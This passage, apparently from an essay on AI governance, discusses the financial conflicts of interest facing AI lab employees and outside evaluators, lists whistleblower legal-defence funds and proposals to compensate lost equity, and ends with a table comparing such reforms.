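"Financially disinterested" could also mean several things. A trustee who runs a charity might own no Anthropic shares but still rely on donors who do. This could become common as staff give their stock away.

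When OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee in 2024, Sam Altman was a member, The Decoder reported. That September, OpenAI removed him and made it a board committee with the power to delay a launch. A committee like this can have authority over releases, which Anthropic's trustees lack, but a lab would also need to make it financially independent.

Outside evaluators have to manage two conflicts of interest, one from the organisation's income and one from its employees' own shares. METR relies on donations and says it doesn't take payment from labs for its evaluations, though labs give it free model access and computing credits. Beth Barnes sold her OpenAI equity to address her own conflict. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute are civil servants, so they have to declare any shares whose value their work could affect and follow their department's instructions about them. That rule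 covers holdings of any size, but it gives managers a good deal of discretion.

Even an evaluator with no shares depends on the lab's permission to test its models. It may soften a report to avoid losing that access.

### Paying for legal costs and lost income

A researcher who expects a dispute with her employer can apply to outside funds. AIWI lists three, all of which also offer free legal advice. LASST, which the litigator Tyler Whitmer founded in 2024, has a fund for AI safety cases that pays legal costs in the United States but not living expenses. Psst.org and The Signals Network work globally and can also help with living costs during a case, mental health and a career change.

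The three may not all be open. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* marked the LASST fund as inactive in April 2026, although AIWI has continued to list it. All three choose their cases and decide how much to give.

AIWI puts typical legal fees in a retaliation case at $20,000 to $200,000, and says whistleblowers' incomes are 7% to 10% lower afterwards on average. These funds could therefore make a big difference to a junior researcher with few savings, but $200,000 is about 1.4% of what the researcher with $14.2 million unvested would forfeit. The loss of income isn't inevitable, since William Saunders, who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, now works at Anthropic.

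*AI and integrity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes going much further and replacing half of the money a whistleblower loses. It argues that sums of $500,000 or more do influence people, who may have been counting on them for a house or their children's schooling. Under this proposal, Daniel Kokotajlo would have received nearly $1 million if OpenAI had cancelled his units. The researcher in the example would receive $7.1 million, enough to pay 35 safety researchers $200,000 each for a year.

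A fund could cap its payments at perhaps $1 million, which would give most people several years of security but would hardly compensate an Anthropic employee for her lost stock. The fund would also have to decide whose warnings deserved the money, and critics could accuse the people it paid of speaking for money, a suspicion that lab staff with stock already face.

The table compares the reforms by the channel each one acts on.

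| Reform | Channel | Who has proposed or adopted it | Main cost | What it leaves untouched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No punishment of critics through vested equity | Company control | Proposed in the "Right to Warn" letter, largely adopted by OpenAI and Anthropic | Very little | Forfeiture and exposure |
| Published exit terms | Company control | No prominent proposal | Very little | Forfeiture and exposure |
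| Shorter or no cliff | Forfeiture | Adopted by OpenAI and xAI, and Anthropic's is six months | Some early leavers keep stock | Nearly all unvested stock |
| Continued vesting after a safety resignation | Forfeiture | No prominent proposal | Up to millions of dollars per leaver, and lost staff | Exposure until she sells |
| Cash pay for evaluators | Exposure, and forfeiture if paid as earned | Proposed on LessWrong | Roughly $57 million to $150 million a year per 100 people | Loyalty, and fear of dismissal |
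| Early sale | Exposure and company control | General share sales exist, but no priority for safety staff | Tax and lost gains | Unvested stock |
| Disclosure of holdings | None directly | Required of publicly funded medical researchers | Privacy, and possibly more biased advice | All three channels |
| Recusal from release decisions | Exposure | Required of US officials | Loss of expertise | The incentives of staff who supply the evidence |
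| Disinterested trustees | Exposure | Adopted by Anthropic | Less control for shareholders | Reliance on staff with stock |
| Outside evaluators | All three, for the evaluator | METR and government institutes | Access to confidential models | Dependence on labs for access |
| Legal defence funds | Forfeiture, indirectly | Three funds listed by AIWI | $20,000 to $200,000 in typical fees | The lost stock itself |
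| Replacing half of a whistleblower's losses | Forfeiture and company control | Proposed on the Effective Altruism Forum | $7.1 million for the researcher in the example | The other half |
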